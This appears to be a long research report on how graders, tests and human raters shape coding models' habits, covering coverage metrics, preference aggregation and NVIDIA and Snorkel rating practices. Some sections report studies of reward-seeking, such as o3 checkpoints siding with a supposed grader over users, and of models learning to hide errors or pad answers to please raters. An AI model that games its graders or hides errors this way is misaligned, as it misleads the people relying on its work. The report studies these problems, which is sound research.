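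In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that reward can affect coding style less directly. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the automated grader preferred code that catches errors and returns a fallback, while users preferred code that fails fast. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Comparing the two copies' code shows whether the model follows the supposed preference of the grader or of users.

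Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. This result averages error handling with two style choices, quotation marks and a way of building lists, although Højmark and colleagues report that the three were quite highly correlated. It suggests that a model's error handling can depend on what it believes will score well, regardless of what the deployment needs. But the grader's preferences were made up, so the experiment can't show what real graders reward.

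### What coverage and mutation scores count

Programmers who distrust checks inside a program can still catch mistakes with tests outside it. They then need some way to tell whether they have tested enough, and the usual measures are:

$$\text{line coverage} = \frac{\text{lines the tests execute}}{\text{all executable lines}} \qquad \text{branch coverage} = \frac{\text{branch outcomes the tests reach}}{\text{all branch outcomes}}$$

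An `if` statement has two branch outcomes, one for true and one for false. A stricter alternative is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the program, called mutants, and reruns the tests on each one:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants that make at least one test fail}}{\text{all mutants}}$$

Here is a test of version B. Each `assert` line fails the test unless the statement after it is true.

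```python
def test_read_port():
    assert read_port({"port": 9000}) == 9000
    assert read_port({"port": [9000]}) == 8080
    assert read_port({"prot": 9000}) == 8080
```

The body of version B has seven executable lines and one `if`. The first assertion runs four lines and one outcome of the `if`, which gives 57% line coverage and 50% branch coverage. The second runs the rest, bringing both figures to 100%. The third adds no coverage, but it asserts that 8080 is the correct result for the misspelt entry. On a server, that behaviour is a fault that should be fixed, but when a colleague fixes it by raising an error, this test will fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

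Mutation testing would not expose the problem either. Suppose the tool creates four mutants: it changes 8080 to 8081, makes the function return nothing instead of the converted value, removes `not` from the type test, and disables the type test entirely. The assertions catch the first three. The fourth survives because `int()` rejects the list anyway, so the score is 75%. Adding an assertion that 9000.5 gives 8080 would raise it to 100%. The surviving mutant does hint that the type test does almost nothing, but the score can't show that the program's current behaviour is wrong, because it only measures how well the tests detect changes to that behaviour.

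Models write such tests for real software. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, show one for a Java method that compares two pieces of text. A bug made the method treat identical texts as different if they were stored differently. Given the corrected method, a model wrote a test that required the texts to be equal, but given the faulty method, it wrote one that required them to be unequal.

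### Does coverage predict which tests find faults?

Large test suites tend to execute more code and find more faults, so coverage and fault detection could rise together just because both depend on the number of tests. In 2014, Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes controlled for size. According to *Silent Success* (2026), they measured 31,000 suites for five Java systems and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and fault detection among suites of the same size. They concluded that nobody should use coverage as a quality target. They measured fault detection using mutants, which are artificially introduced faults, rather than bugs that programmers had made.

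Later studies had mixed results. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises work by Kochhar and colleagues that found a moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in one large system and a strong one in another. It also reports that Chekam and colleagues found that fault detection rises significantly only once coverage is high. This could explain some of the disagreement, since slightly increasing coverage in poorly covered programs would then bring little benefit.

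Other researchers questioned what the 2014 study had measured. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between a test suite's effectiveness and its number of assertions, which coverage does not measure. It also reports that coverage and effectiveness are more strongly correlated in artificially assembled test suites than in suites developers wrote. Inozemtseva and Holmes assembled their suites by drawing tests at random from each project, so even the modest correlation they found may be higher than developer-written suites would give.

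Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis for tests written by language models. They took 318 Java methods with known bugs and had 11 models write over 100,000 tests for the faulty and corrected versions. A suite detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected method and failed on the faulty one. Suite size mattered little. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a model writes each suite for a single method, so the number of tests reflects what that method needs. When tests are drawn at random from a whole project, each extra test brings in another part of the program.

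Coverage was informative when the models saw the corrected code. Models with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, although this comparison has only 13 points, one for each model and setting. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was usually below 0.2, so coverage helped to pick a good model but not to pick a good suite from that model. When the models saw the faulty code, Zhao and colleagues found that coverage barely predicted whether the tests would find the bug.

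The last result matters most for version B, whose fault is in the code a model would be given. If a company had a model write tests for such code and then rewarded programs for passing them, it would be rewarding the fault. Evaluations seldom cover this case. Only one of the earlier studies Zhao and colleagues reviewed gave the models faulty code to test.

### Tests written by coding agents

Model-written tests often reach almost every line, so coverage does little to distinguish one suite from another. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that line coverage was close to 100% for most suites while mutation scores varied widely, with a correlation of 0.11 between the two. Suites with more assertions had somewhat lower mutation scores (a correlation of −0.27), the opposite of what Zhang and Mesbah found. This doesn't show that extra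 assertions do harm, because harder classes may get longer suites. But a rater who takes a long list of tests as a sign of quality would be using an unreliable measure.

Agents also write tests more often than people do, at least in projects set up for them. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, analysed about 1.25 million commits (saved sets of changes) made during 2025 in 2,168 projects with configuration files for coding agents. Of the 48,563 commits that agents wrote or co-wrote, 23% added or changed tests, compared with 13% of the others.

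Hora and Robbes were mainly interested in mocks, which replace a real component during a test. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they are hard to avoid when the real component charges a credit card. But a test with a mock is only reliable if the mock behaves enough like the real component. If a test of the server's start-up replaces `read_port` with a mock that always returns 9000, it will pass with both version A and version B, even when the configuration file contains `prot`, because the real function never runs.

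Among commits that touched tests, 36% of agAgents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. Some of that gap comes from differences between projects. In the 179 projects where agents were most active, the median was 36% for agents and 28% for other commits, which Hora and Robbes class as a small effect. In 282 projects with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%, a negligible effect. The true difference could be larger, because the researchers identified agents by their names in the commit records and would have counted unlabelled AI code as human.

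The study counts mocks but doesn't judge whether any were excessive. Hora and Robbes detected them by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the code, which was correct for 94 of the 100 commits they checked by hand. They quote Kent Beck, who popularised test-driven development, complaining that a model will use a mock even when the actual object would be fine. They suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically but worse at checking how real components interact. Coverage doesn't measure this difference. The start-up test with the fake `read_port` still runs every line of start-up code after the call, so those lines count as tested in the coverage report.

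## What a reward model learns when raters disagree

A company may well hire both raters who like comments and raters who delete them, or some who expect defensive checks and others who learned to let programs crash. The reward model still has to give each program a single score. For the port function, a short calculation shows how a modest majority among the raters becomes nearly a fixed habit in the coding model.

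### From a split vote to a habit

Suppose the raters are of two kinds. Generalists, 70% of the pool, judge the code on a quick read and choose B, the documented version with the fallback, 80% of the time. Maintainers, the other 30%, have had to trace silent failures and choose B only 5% of the time. These figures are invented for illustration. If the company pools the labels without recording who gave them, the share of comparisons that B wins is

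$$w = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.05 = 0.575$$

Let $\sigma(g)$ stand for the Bradley–Terry chance that B wins when its score is $g$ points ahead of A's. Training looks for the scores that make the actual labels least surprising. For a pair that raters have compared many times, it minimises

$$L(g) = -w \ln \sigma(g) - (1-w) \ln \sigma(-g), \qquad g = r_B - r_A$$

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the observed share $w$, which means $g = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. Here $g$ is $\ln(0.575/0.425)$, or about 0.30 in B's favour. B's lead shrinks as maintainers join the pool, and A overtakes B once maintainers make up more than 40% of it.

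So far nothing has gone wrong, since the reward model correctly predicts a 57.5% vote for B. The exaggeration comes in the next step. Rafailov and colleagues give the formula for the ideal end point of training when the company maximises reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

$$\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{P_0(B)}{P_0(A)} \, e^{(r_B - r_A)/\beta}$$

Here $P_0$ is a program's probability under the starting model, $P$ is its probability after training, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With the paper's default $\beta$ of 0.1, a starting model that wrote A and B equally often would write B about 95% of the time after training. With 0.5, the paper's value for summaries, it would write B 65% of the time. The raters do not choose $\beta$. Real training may stop well short of the ideal, and a real model chooses among far more than two programs, but the shift is in the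 same direction.

Companies often collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice, which makes the result even more extreme. If three raters drawn independently from this pool vote on each pair, B wins the majority vote 61% of the time, and the ideal end point at $\beta = 0.1$ rises to 99%.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how reward models handle disagreement between raters, using two collections of general chatbot answers with several labels per pair. Raters clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. Chatbot mistakes contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively, of the disagreements examined by hand. Length, formatting and vague requests were more common causes. Yet standard reward models scored the two answers about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

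### Pooled labels as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, and so is the project the rater had in mind. They prove that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to such labels ranks the answers by their Borda count:

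$$\text{BC}(a) = \text{the average, over the alternatives } b, \text{ of } P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Borda count is a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below it. The reward model ranks programs the same way because minimizing the loss makes each program's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. A program with a higher score has more predicted wins against every opponent, so ranking programs by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

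With two programs this is simply majority rule. A third can change the outcome:

```python
def rp(c): return int(c["port"])
```

Version C behaves exactly like A, but its names are uninformative. Suppose generalists choose either A or B over C 90% of the time. Maintainers also choose A over C 90% of the time, but they choose C over B just as often, because C stops when someone misspells the entry.

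| Program | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 42.5% | 90% | 66% |
| B | 57.5% | – | 66% | 62% |
| C | 10% | 34% | – | 22% |

A now scores about 0.13 higher than B, although B still beats A head to head and no rater has changed their mind. Whoever decides which candidates raters see therefore has some influence over which one wins. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case where raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The paper also shows that direct preference optimisation follows the Borda count, so dropping the reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

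The theorem assumes unlimited data, every pair compared equally often, and a score that can take any value for any program. In practice, most programs appear only once in the training data, so a reward model has to generalise from features such as docstrings. Training moves the scores towards the Borda count, but the actual scores may differ from it.

It also gives too little weight to how strongly people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out, which greatly harms the minority who need them. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model should instead maximise the average reward over all types of user.

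For the port function, a generalist's reward is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, higher for B than for A, and a maintainer's is $\ln 19$, or 2.94, higher for A than for B. If these rewards are averaged across the pool, A scores higher once maintainers exceed 32% of raters, compared with 40% when the labels are pooled. With 35% maintainers and $\beta = 0.1$, a model trained on the pooled labels would write B 82% of the time, while one trained on the average reward would write it 22% of the time.

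This calculation assumes that raters who choose more consistently feel more strongly. But maintainers may choose A so reliably because the fault in B is obvious to them, not because it matters more to them than documentation does to generalists. In any case, both papers prove that nobody can recover the average reward from anonymous comparisons alone. A pool of identical, nearly indifferent raters who each chose B 57.5% of the time would produce the same labels as this pool of opposed raters.

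Under a Borda count, raters can also gain by voting tactically. A maintainer who wanted to stop the model from learning silent fallbacks could vote against B in every pair, even when the alternative was worse.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) attributes the pooled reward to a "mythical user" and calculates how badly real users could fare, on average, under a model trained to please that user. In the worst case, the loss from standard training grows exponentially with how decisively users choose between answers. With Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats head to head, the loss grows only in proportion to that decisiveness. In the example with three programs, Nash learning would pick B with or without C, because B beats both rivals, even though B hides the misspelt entry.

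### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version of their method, an answer has a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$, and the predicted chance that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\tau_a^2 + \tau_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. A large $\tau$ suggests that the answer's value depends on something the model can't see.

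They tested this on chatbot data in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The model wasn't told which criterion applied to each pair. When they trained on either half alone, the text of the answers accounted for at least 77% of the variation in scores. On the combined data the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the hidden criterion.

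They then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each range instead of the mean. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking by the bottom 1% with a second version of the method cut this to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

If version B's scores have a wide range, a company could infer that raters were imagining different projects, or the coding model could ask what should happen when the entry is missing. The cautious ranking is less useful here. A's worst case is a desktop program that won't start, and B's is a server on the wrong port, so both would have poor scores at the bottom of their ranges. Ranking by the worst 1% also nearly gives a small group of raters a veto, which makes sense for dangerous advice but not for docstrings.

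### How a polished mistake can win

Everything up to this point could be a matter of taste. Now suppose the specification requires an error when the entry is missing, so that B is simply wrong. Let $q$ be the chance that a rater notices the bug and therefore chooses the correct program. A rater who misses it chooses the more polished program with probability $s$. If the wrong program is the polished one, it wins with probability

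$$(1-q)\,s$$

This exceeds one half whenever $q < 1 - \frac{1}{2s}$. At $s = 0.8$, the wrong program wins most comparisons if raters catch the bug less than 37.5% of the time. If raters care less about polish and $s$ is 0.6, the threshold drops to 17%. How often raters catch bugs has to be measured experimentally.

The wrong program won't always be the more polished one. Suppose correctness and polish are unrelated, with $q = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$. A polished correct program then beats a plain wrong one 84% of the time, and a polished wrong program beats a plain correct one 64% of the time. If the reward model adds separate points for correctness and polish, those win rates imply 0.54 points for correctness and 1.12 for polish. A program with both still scores highest, so the reward doesn't encourage the coding model to add bugs. The danger arises when the two conflict, as when a catch-all clause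 makes a program look sturdier by hiding its errors.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general proof for raters who see only part of what a system did and fill in the rest with their beliefs. Standard training maximises how good the work looks to those raters. If the trained system doesn't behave in the best way, it must be making its work look better than it is, sacrificing some actual quality to make a good impression, or both.

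Their example is an assistant that installs software and can redirect error messages to a place the user never sees. If raters take the lack of an error message to mean success, the assistant learns to hide errors. Version B hides the problem in much the same way when an entry is misspelt. Unlike the user in the example, a rater can read all of B's code, but a rater who only reads it doesn't see it run on the faulty file.

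One assumption behind the formula for the polished mistake is that $q$ is the same for all bugs. Suppose half the bugs are obvious and raters catch 70% of them, while the other half are subtle and raters catch 5%. The average is still 37.5%, so at $s = 0.8$ the formula gives the polished wrong program a 50% chance of winning a comparison. But it would win only 24% of comparisons when its bug is obvious and 76% when it is subtle. Training would then discourage the obvious bugs, which users would probably have noticed anyway.

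Adding raters and taking a majority vote helps only when each rater is more likely than not to be right. If three independent raters would each choose the wrong program 64% of the time, the majority would choose it 70% of the time. Raters who share the same training and short deadline may also miss the same bugs, in which case more votes add little.

Polish might itself change $q$. B's docstring mentions the fallback, which could help a careful reader spot the problem or reassure a hurried one that the author had thought about errors. Raters can also mistakenly see a bug in the correct program and reject it.

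Running tests first should help more than adding raters. If tests remove a share $t$ of wrong programs before a rater sees them, the chance that a polished wrong program passes the tests and wins falls to $(1-t)(1-q)s$. With $t = 0.5$, $q = 0.2$ and $s = 0.8$, that is 32%. This assumes that tests and raters miss different bugs. A test suite that uses only well-formed files misses the fault in B. Once both programs pass, the label depends only on the rater, and a hurried rater would probably miss the fault too.

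### Adding context or separating the criteria

The pooled calculation applies only when the request leaves out the detail behind the raters' disagreement. If the request included the fact that the program runs on a server where every installation must set a port, many generalists might choose A. If their rate of choosing B fell from 80% to 20%, B would win 15.5% of comparisons. A request for a desktop program could lead more raters to choose B, and one reward model could learn both preferences because its input includes the request as well as the code. The engineers whom Mokhova and colleagues surveyed would probably approve of a model that did this, since they said their preferences depended on the project and the company.

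Developers rarely put all this in a request, but they could save some of it as settings. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (2026) lists settings for documentation (docstrings, inline comments or no comments unless asked), testing style, and whether to favour readability, speed or memory use. A setting for comments would be easy to write, but one that covers the consequences of a wrong port would be harder. The training data would also have to include pairs in which the right answer changes with the setting.

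Another remedy is to score each quality separately. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained reward models on more than 350,000 pairs of programs, most of them with an instruction naming one criterion: correctness, speed, memory use, security, or readability and maintainability. It found that earlier reward models were much worse at judging qualities other than correctness. Athene-RM-70B, one of the strongest, picked the better program in 88% of correctness pairs but 75% of readability and maintainability pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The largest Themis model reached 94% and 88%.

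The benefit depended on someone naming the criterion to judge. When Paul and colleagues gave their 8-billion-parameter model a general instruction listing all five, its average accuracy was 88.2%, barely above the 87.9% of a version trained without any criteria. A company that scores five qualities separately also has to decide how to weight them before it can choose between A and B. Scoring them separately also doesn't resolve disagreements within a criterion. Generalists might call B more maintainable because it has documentation, while maintainers might choose A because its failures are visible.

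### Personal models and unstable preferences

Personalised reward models would let each side get the code it prefers. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons. In the port example, a generalist's model would favour B by a factor of about a million at $\beta = 0.1$, and a maintainer's would favour A by an even larger factor. Shirali and colleagues point out the resources needed to train and store so many models.

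The data may not be enough to tell raters apart. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for study don't reliably include rater IDs. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), researchers can't identify hidden types of rater from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI's contractors ranked four or more answers at a time for InstructGPT. A company that collects such rankings could keep them whole instead of only splitting them into pairs.

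For code, *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) tests whether assistants can learn a developer's preferences over several sessions. It uses written personas, including an "Over-Engineering Architect" who cares more about design patterns than about minimal working code. Such a character is probably more consistent than most real developers. Personalisation is also a problem when other people have to maintain the code, because an assistant that satisfied the architect might leave the rest of the team with layers of structure that nobody else wanted. A model for each team would suit shared code better, and the JetBrains developers who had worked on one codebase seemed to agree more than strangers did.

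Personalisation also assumes that a rater has a settled preference to learn. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't reflect one. Psychologists and pollsters have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. In a collection of chatbot ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where the same person gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference.

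Inconsistent ratings do not necessarily cancel out when averaged. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which suggests that inattention is not the full explanation. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces a better reward model. They also concede that choices between clearly better and worse answers probably reflect stable preferences.

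None of their data concerned code. It is easier to judge whether a program crashes than whether a greeting is good, so labels about correctness may be more consistent than labels about comments. Raters did seem to contradict themselves often in the readability ratings that Vitale and colleagues examined. A company could easily check whether its raters are consistent by showing them the port functions again a few weeks later, in the opposite order. A personal model would have something to learn if the generalists' 80% came from four in five who always chose B, but it would be fitting noise if each of them switched from one occasion to the next.

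Raters can all get a perfect score on that check and still mean different things by the same word, as long as each uses it consistently, a problem Ghafouri and colleagues also raise. For example, one rater might always take "maintainable" to mean "well commented" while another always takes it to mean "short", and both would pass.

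## Who the raters are and what they are told to value

A company can define a word like "maintainable" in its raters' instructions, which can also settle disputes before anyone compares two programs. Most of these instructions are not public. Lambert describes them as intricate, with many corner cases and priorities, and adds that the default terms of contracts with data suppliers often prohibit buyers from publishing what they receive. The fullest public account of people rating code comes from the chip maker NVIDIA.

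### NVIDIA's code raters

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 comparisons of chatbot answers, including 8,857 about code. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions worked on the whole collection, with three to five judging each pair. Scale AI, a company that recruits and manages raters, supplied those who judged code. They needed work experience in software engineering, but the paper doesn't give their seniority, employers or strongest programming languages.

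Scale AI also supplied the raters for general questions, but the two groups lived in very different places:

| Country | Share of code raters | Share of general raters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.3% | 57.3% |
| India | 19.9% | 2.8% |
| Egypt | 15.4% | under 0.05% |
| Canada | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| Palestine | 4.7% | none |
| United Kingdom | 3.4% | 16.9% |

Wang and colleagues don't break down the raters' choices by country, so the table can't show whether engineers in Egypt want more comments than engineers in the United States. Scale AI set pay according to the project, the skills it needed and the local cost of living, but the paper gives no amounts.

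The requests for code came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. Python accounted for 38% of them, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS together for another 23%. Seventeen models wrote the replies. A rater read the conversation and two possible replies, usually a mixture of code and explanation, and chose one of six options from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The scale had no option for a tie, though raters could reject both replies. They also wrote a sentence or two to justify the choice. They could search the web but couldn't use a language model. They judged the code as part of a chat reply, and nobody on their team would have to maintain it.

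### An instruction to look for comments

Beyond its general guidelines, NVIDIA asked the code raters to assess whether the code had sufficient comments and whether it followed established coding styles, for which the paper cites Google's style guides. Asking for sufficient comments favors one side of a question on which Mokhova and colleagues' experts sharply disagreed. It also sets a minimum but no maximum, although the JetBrains developers disliked too much explanation as well as too little. The general guidelines let raters mark down repetition and irrelevant information, but each rater has to decide whether a comment that repeats the code counts as either.

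An instruction can have a large effect even if few raters follow it. Suppose raters split evenly on whether the more heavily commented of two programs is better, and then one in five sets personal taste aside and obeys the instruction. The share that chooses the commented program becomes

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

With the same $\beta$ of 0.1 as in the port example, a model that initially wrote the commented version half the time would end up writing it about 98% of the time. The figures are invented, but they show that a company whose raters are evenly split can make its model choose one version almost every time by adding one line to the raters' instructions.

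NVIDIA's guidelines would probably lead raters to choose version B of the port function. They rank overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. If a request is ambiguous, raters should generally prefer the answer that addresses the ambiguity. B's docstring states what happens when no valid port is configured, while readers of A have to work that out themselves, and only B has comments. Raters who consider two answers tied should lean slightly towards the shorter one, which is A, but few would consider these two tied.

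Google's Python style guide, however, favors A. It warns against catching every exception and against writing comments that merely describe the code, and B does both. A rater has to know the guide to notice this, but anyone can see that A has no comments.

The guidelines also let raters choose the strongest preference, "much better", either when one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, or when there are major differences in readability and formatting. Correctness comes first when the two conflict, but raters can apply that rule only if they find the mistake.

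### High agreement after filtering

Wang and colleagues report very high agreement for the code pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.897 out of 1. This seems at odds with the studies in which programmers disagreed about readability and comments, but the main reason is probably that NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement before measuring it. For each pair, it kept the three ratings that were closest together, and it dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

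Suppose five raters compare two answers on NVIDIA's scale, where −3 means the first answer is much better and 3 means the second is. They give −2, −2, 1, 2 and 2. NVIDIA would keep 1, 2 and 2, whose average rounds to 2. The published label would then rate the second answer as better, show three raters in close agreement, and leave out the two who clearly preferred the first. If the answers were the port functions, those two raters could be the maintainers.

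The companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), justifies discarding outliers on the grounds that they tended to be mistakes when inspected. That makes sense when four raters think an answer is perfect and a fifth has misread it. But if only one rater notices that B hides a misspelt entry, the same rule removes the only rating that took the fault into account. The high kappa is evidence that the remaining ratings are consistent, but it is weak evidence about whether software engineers agree.

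The measure also counts two opposite ratings as a much smaller disagreement if both are slight, so raters can prefer different programs without lowering the figure much.

### What the labels favour

The code answers that raters preferred averaged 2,285 characters, 19% more than the ones they rejected. The difference was 9% for general questions and 4% for questions in languages other than English. Longer answers may have been better, and the count includes explanations outside the code. Wang and colleagues also searched the raters' written reasons for words about length and detail, and found them in 38% of the reasons for code and 31% of those for general questions. They attribute the difference to the instruction about comments. But they counted "concise" and "detailed" as the same topic and didn't search for the word "comment", so the results can't confirm that explanation.

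Edits are clearer evidence of what the instructions encourage. For the companion dataset, NVIDIA asked people with similar qualifications to write feedback on code, again including whether it had enough comments, and then had others revise the answers to follow that feedback. The revisions lengthened code answers by an average of 782 characters, or about 35%. They added only 34 characters to general answers and removed 28 from science answers. The paper suggests that the editors added comments, explanations and handling for cases the original had missed, such as running on Windows. It doesn't report how much each contributed to the increase. The extra handling might fix a real omission, or it might be the sort of precaution that the developers in Luo and colleagues' study disliked.

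Wang and colleagues also trained separate reward models on different parts of the data and tested them on RM-Bench, which pairs a correct answer with a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the wrong one in the easy version, and the reverse is true in the hard version.

| Labels used for training | Correct answer is more polished | Wrong answer is more polished |
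|---|---|---|
| Code only | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Science and technology only | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General only | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Multilingual only | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The model trained on code labels had the highest accuracy when polish and correctness went together, but was barely better than chance when they conflicted. RM-Bench also covers chat, mathematics and safety, so these figures aren't specific to code. But on JudgeBench's coding questions, the same model picked the correct answer 54.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on science and technology labels. All the published percentages for those questions fit a set of 42 pairs, which would make the difference only five pairs.

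Wang and colleagues think the code labels did badly because both benchmarks measure only correctness, while their raters also considered comments and style. They suggest combining the labels with data about correctness. Their explanation is plausible, but raters who missed bugs would produce a similar result. To tell these explanations apart, NVIDIA would have needed a second group of engineers to rate the same pairs without the instruction about comments.

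The preference for length grew during training. Wang and colleagues trained a chat model with a reward model built from the general, science and code labels, in which the preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. The chat model's average answer on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, grew from 3,790 characters to 13,133. Training with the multilingual reward model instead made answers about 5% shorter. Wang and colleagues suspect that the chat model was exploiting the raters' preference for longer answers, the kind of exaggeration we would expect from the port example. The lengths are for whole answers on many subjects, so they don't show how many comments the model added to its code.

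### Marlin

Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (June 2026) describes a more recent project with different priorities, which the data company Snorkel AI was doing for Anthropic under the internal name Marlin. About 1,000 software engineers were giving feedback on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Two contractors said they earned $280 for a task that took about an hour, sometimes longer if Snorkel's reviewers sent it back.

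Each contractor picked a software project from a list of thousands on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and requested a change to it. Two models attempted the change, and the contractor chose the better result, then sent follow-up requests to test how the models handled the conversation. The contractors didn't know which model versions they were comparing. Unlike NVIDIA's raters, they could judge new code against the rest of a real project.

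Business Insider describes two tasks. In one, the contractor asked for a reorganisation of how a system stored information about its own runs, to make the code clearer without changing what the product did. The other was a security fix for MLflow, an open-source machine-learning tool. Attackers could make it run their commands when it installed Python packages, and the fix had to block those commands while still accepting every permitted installation option. The instructions for this second task listed correctness, security, reliability and maintainability as the criteria.

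Correctness and security are fairly concrete here, since a contractor could test the code with both an attack and a permitted option. "Reliability" and "maintainability" depend more on the rater's judgment. For the port function, one engineer might call B more reliable because the server always starts, while another might choose A because the server never starts on the wrong port. One contractor said the project was meant to teach Claude Code to write simplified, easier-to-maintain code. A rater who took that as the goal would probably choose A, even though NVIDIA's guidelines favour B. The same engineer could therefore give the same pair opposite labels when working for different companies.

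Marlin's contractors also judged answers to requests they had written themselves. Lambert lists this arrangement among the open questions in collecting preferences, and credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring it. The worry is that people may reward an answer for agreeing with them. The arrangement also has an advantage for code, because the person who asked for `read_port` may know what should happen when the entry is missing. But if they haven't thought about a missing entry, code that ignores that case may look right to them.

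The evidence for this is thin. It comes from contractor interviews and project documents, and neither Anthropic nor Snorkel responded to Business Insider's requests for comment. dev.ua's *The “Invisible Army” of Developers* repeats the account without adding an independent source. Business Insider doesn't explain how Anthropic used the choices in training or how much they counted compared with tests.

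### Style rules without raters

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it trained Llama 3, is now dated, but it shows how a company can put its own taste into the training data without asking a rater. For each request, a model typically generated 10 to 30 answers, and a reward model selected the best one as a training example. For code requests, Meta gave the model extra instructions intended to make the code more readable, better documented and more thorough.

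The paper gives a before-and-after example of a function that counts the ways to climb a staircase. The new version uses less memory because it keeps two running values instead of a whole array. It also adds comments, including "Base cases" above two lines that return the answers for one and two steps. Meta calls the added comments necessary. Many programmers would agree with the memory change but delete that comment, while a model trained on the example learns both changes together.

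Meta also had its models generate more than 2.7 million synthetic examples for training on code. For about a million of them, Meta found that requiring the model to explain its reasoning in comments helped. Another 1.2 million or so covered explanation, documentation and debugging, and some of these started with a model adding comments and docstrings to existing code. Unless Meta later removed the comments, Llama 3 could have learned to comment heavily from these examples even if every rater preferred code without comments.

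Meta then used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score the selected answers, with one point for correct code and one for good style, and kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark results initially fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the difficult requests. Meta revised answers to some of the hardest requests until they passed, which recovered the lost performance and left the style requirement in place. The paper doesn't specify how much of the drop came from each criterion, or what counted as good style.

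Apart from Cursor's description of its reward, other companies' criteria are hard to find. *xAI Human Data*, a contractor's account of rating code for xAI, lists correctness, maintainability, performance, security, test coverage, fit to the task and whether the code would be plausible in production. The contractor also describes ranking answers using tests and records of what the model did, which should catch more faults than only reading the answers. A personal web page is weak evidence of xAI's policy, but this one suggests that some raters are told to value test coverage.

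### What a rater's background could change

The few measured effects of background, such as Buse and Weimer's finding about experience, concern how readable or understandable people find code. None of the participants in those studies were professional engineers choosing between models' answers, and most claims about how background affects such raters are plausible guesses.

Seniority is an obvious candidate, since experienced engineers are more likely to have traced a silent failure. Snorkel AI's *Join our expert community*, a recruitment page for coding work, gives professional experience more weight than any particular degree. It also limits the work to contractors based in the United States and excludes residents of California. The page isn't about Marlin, but a rule like that would exclude many engineers at the largest software companies. This would change the labels only if those engineers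 judge code differently, which the page doesn't address.

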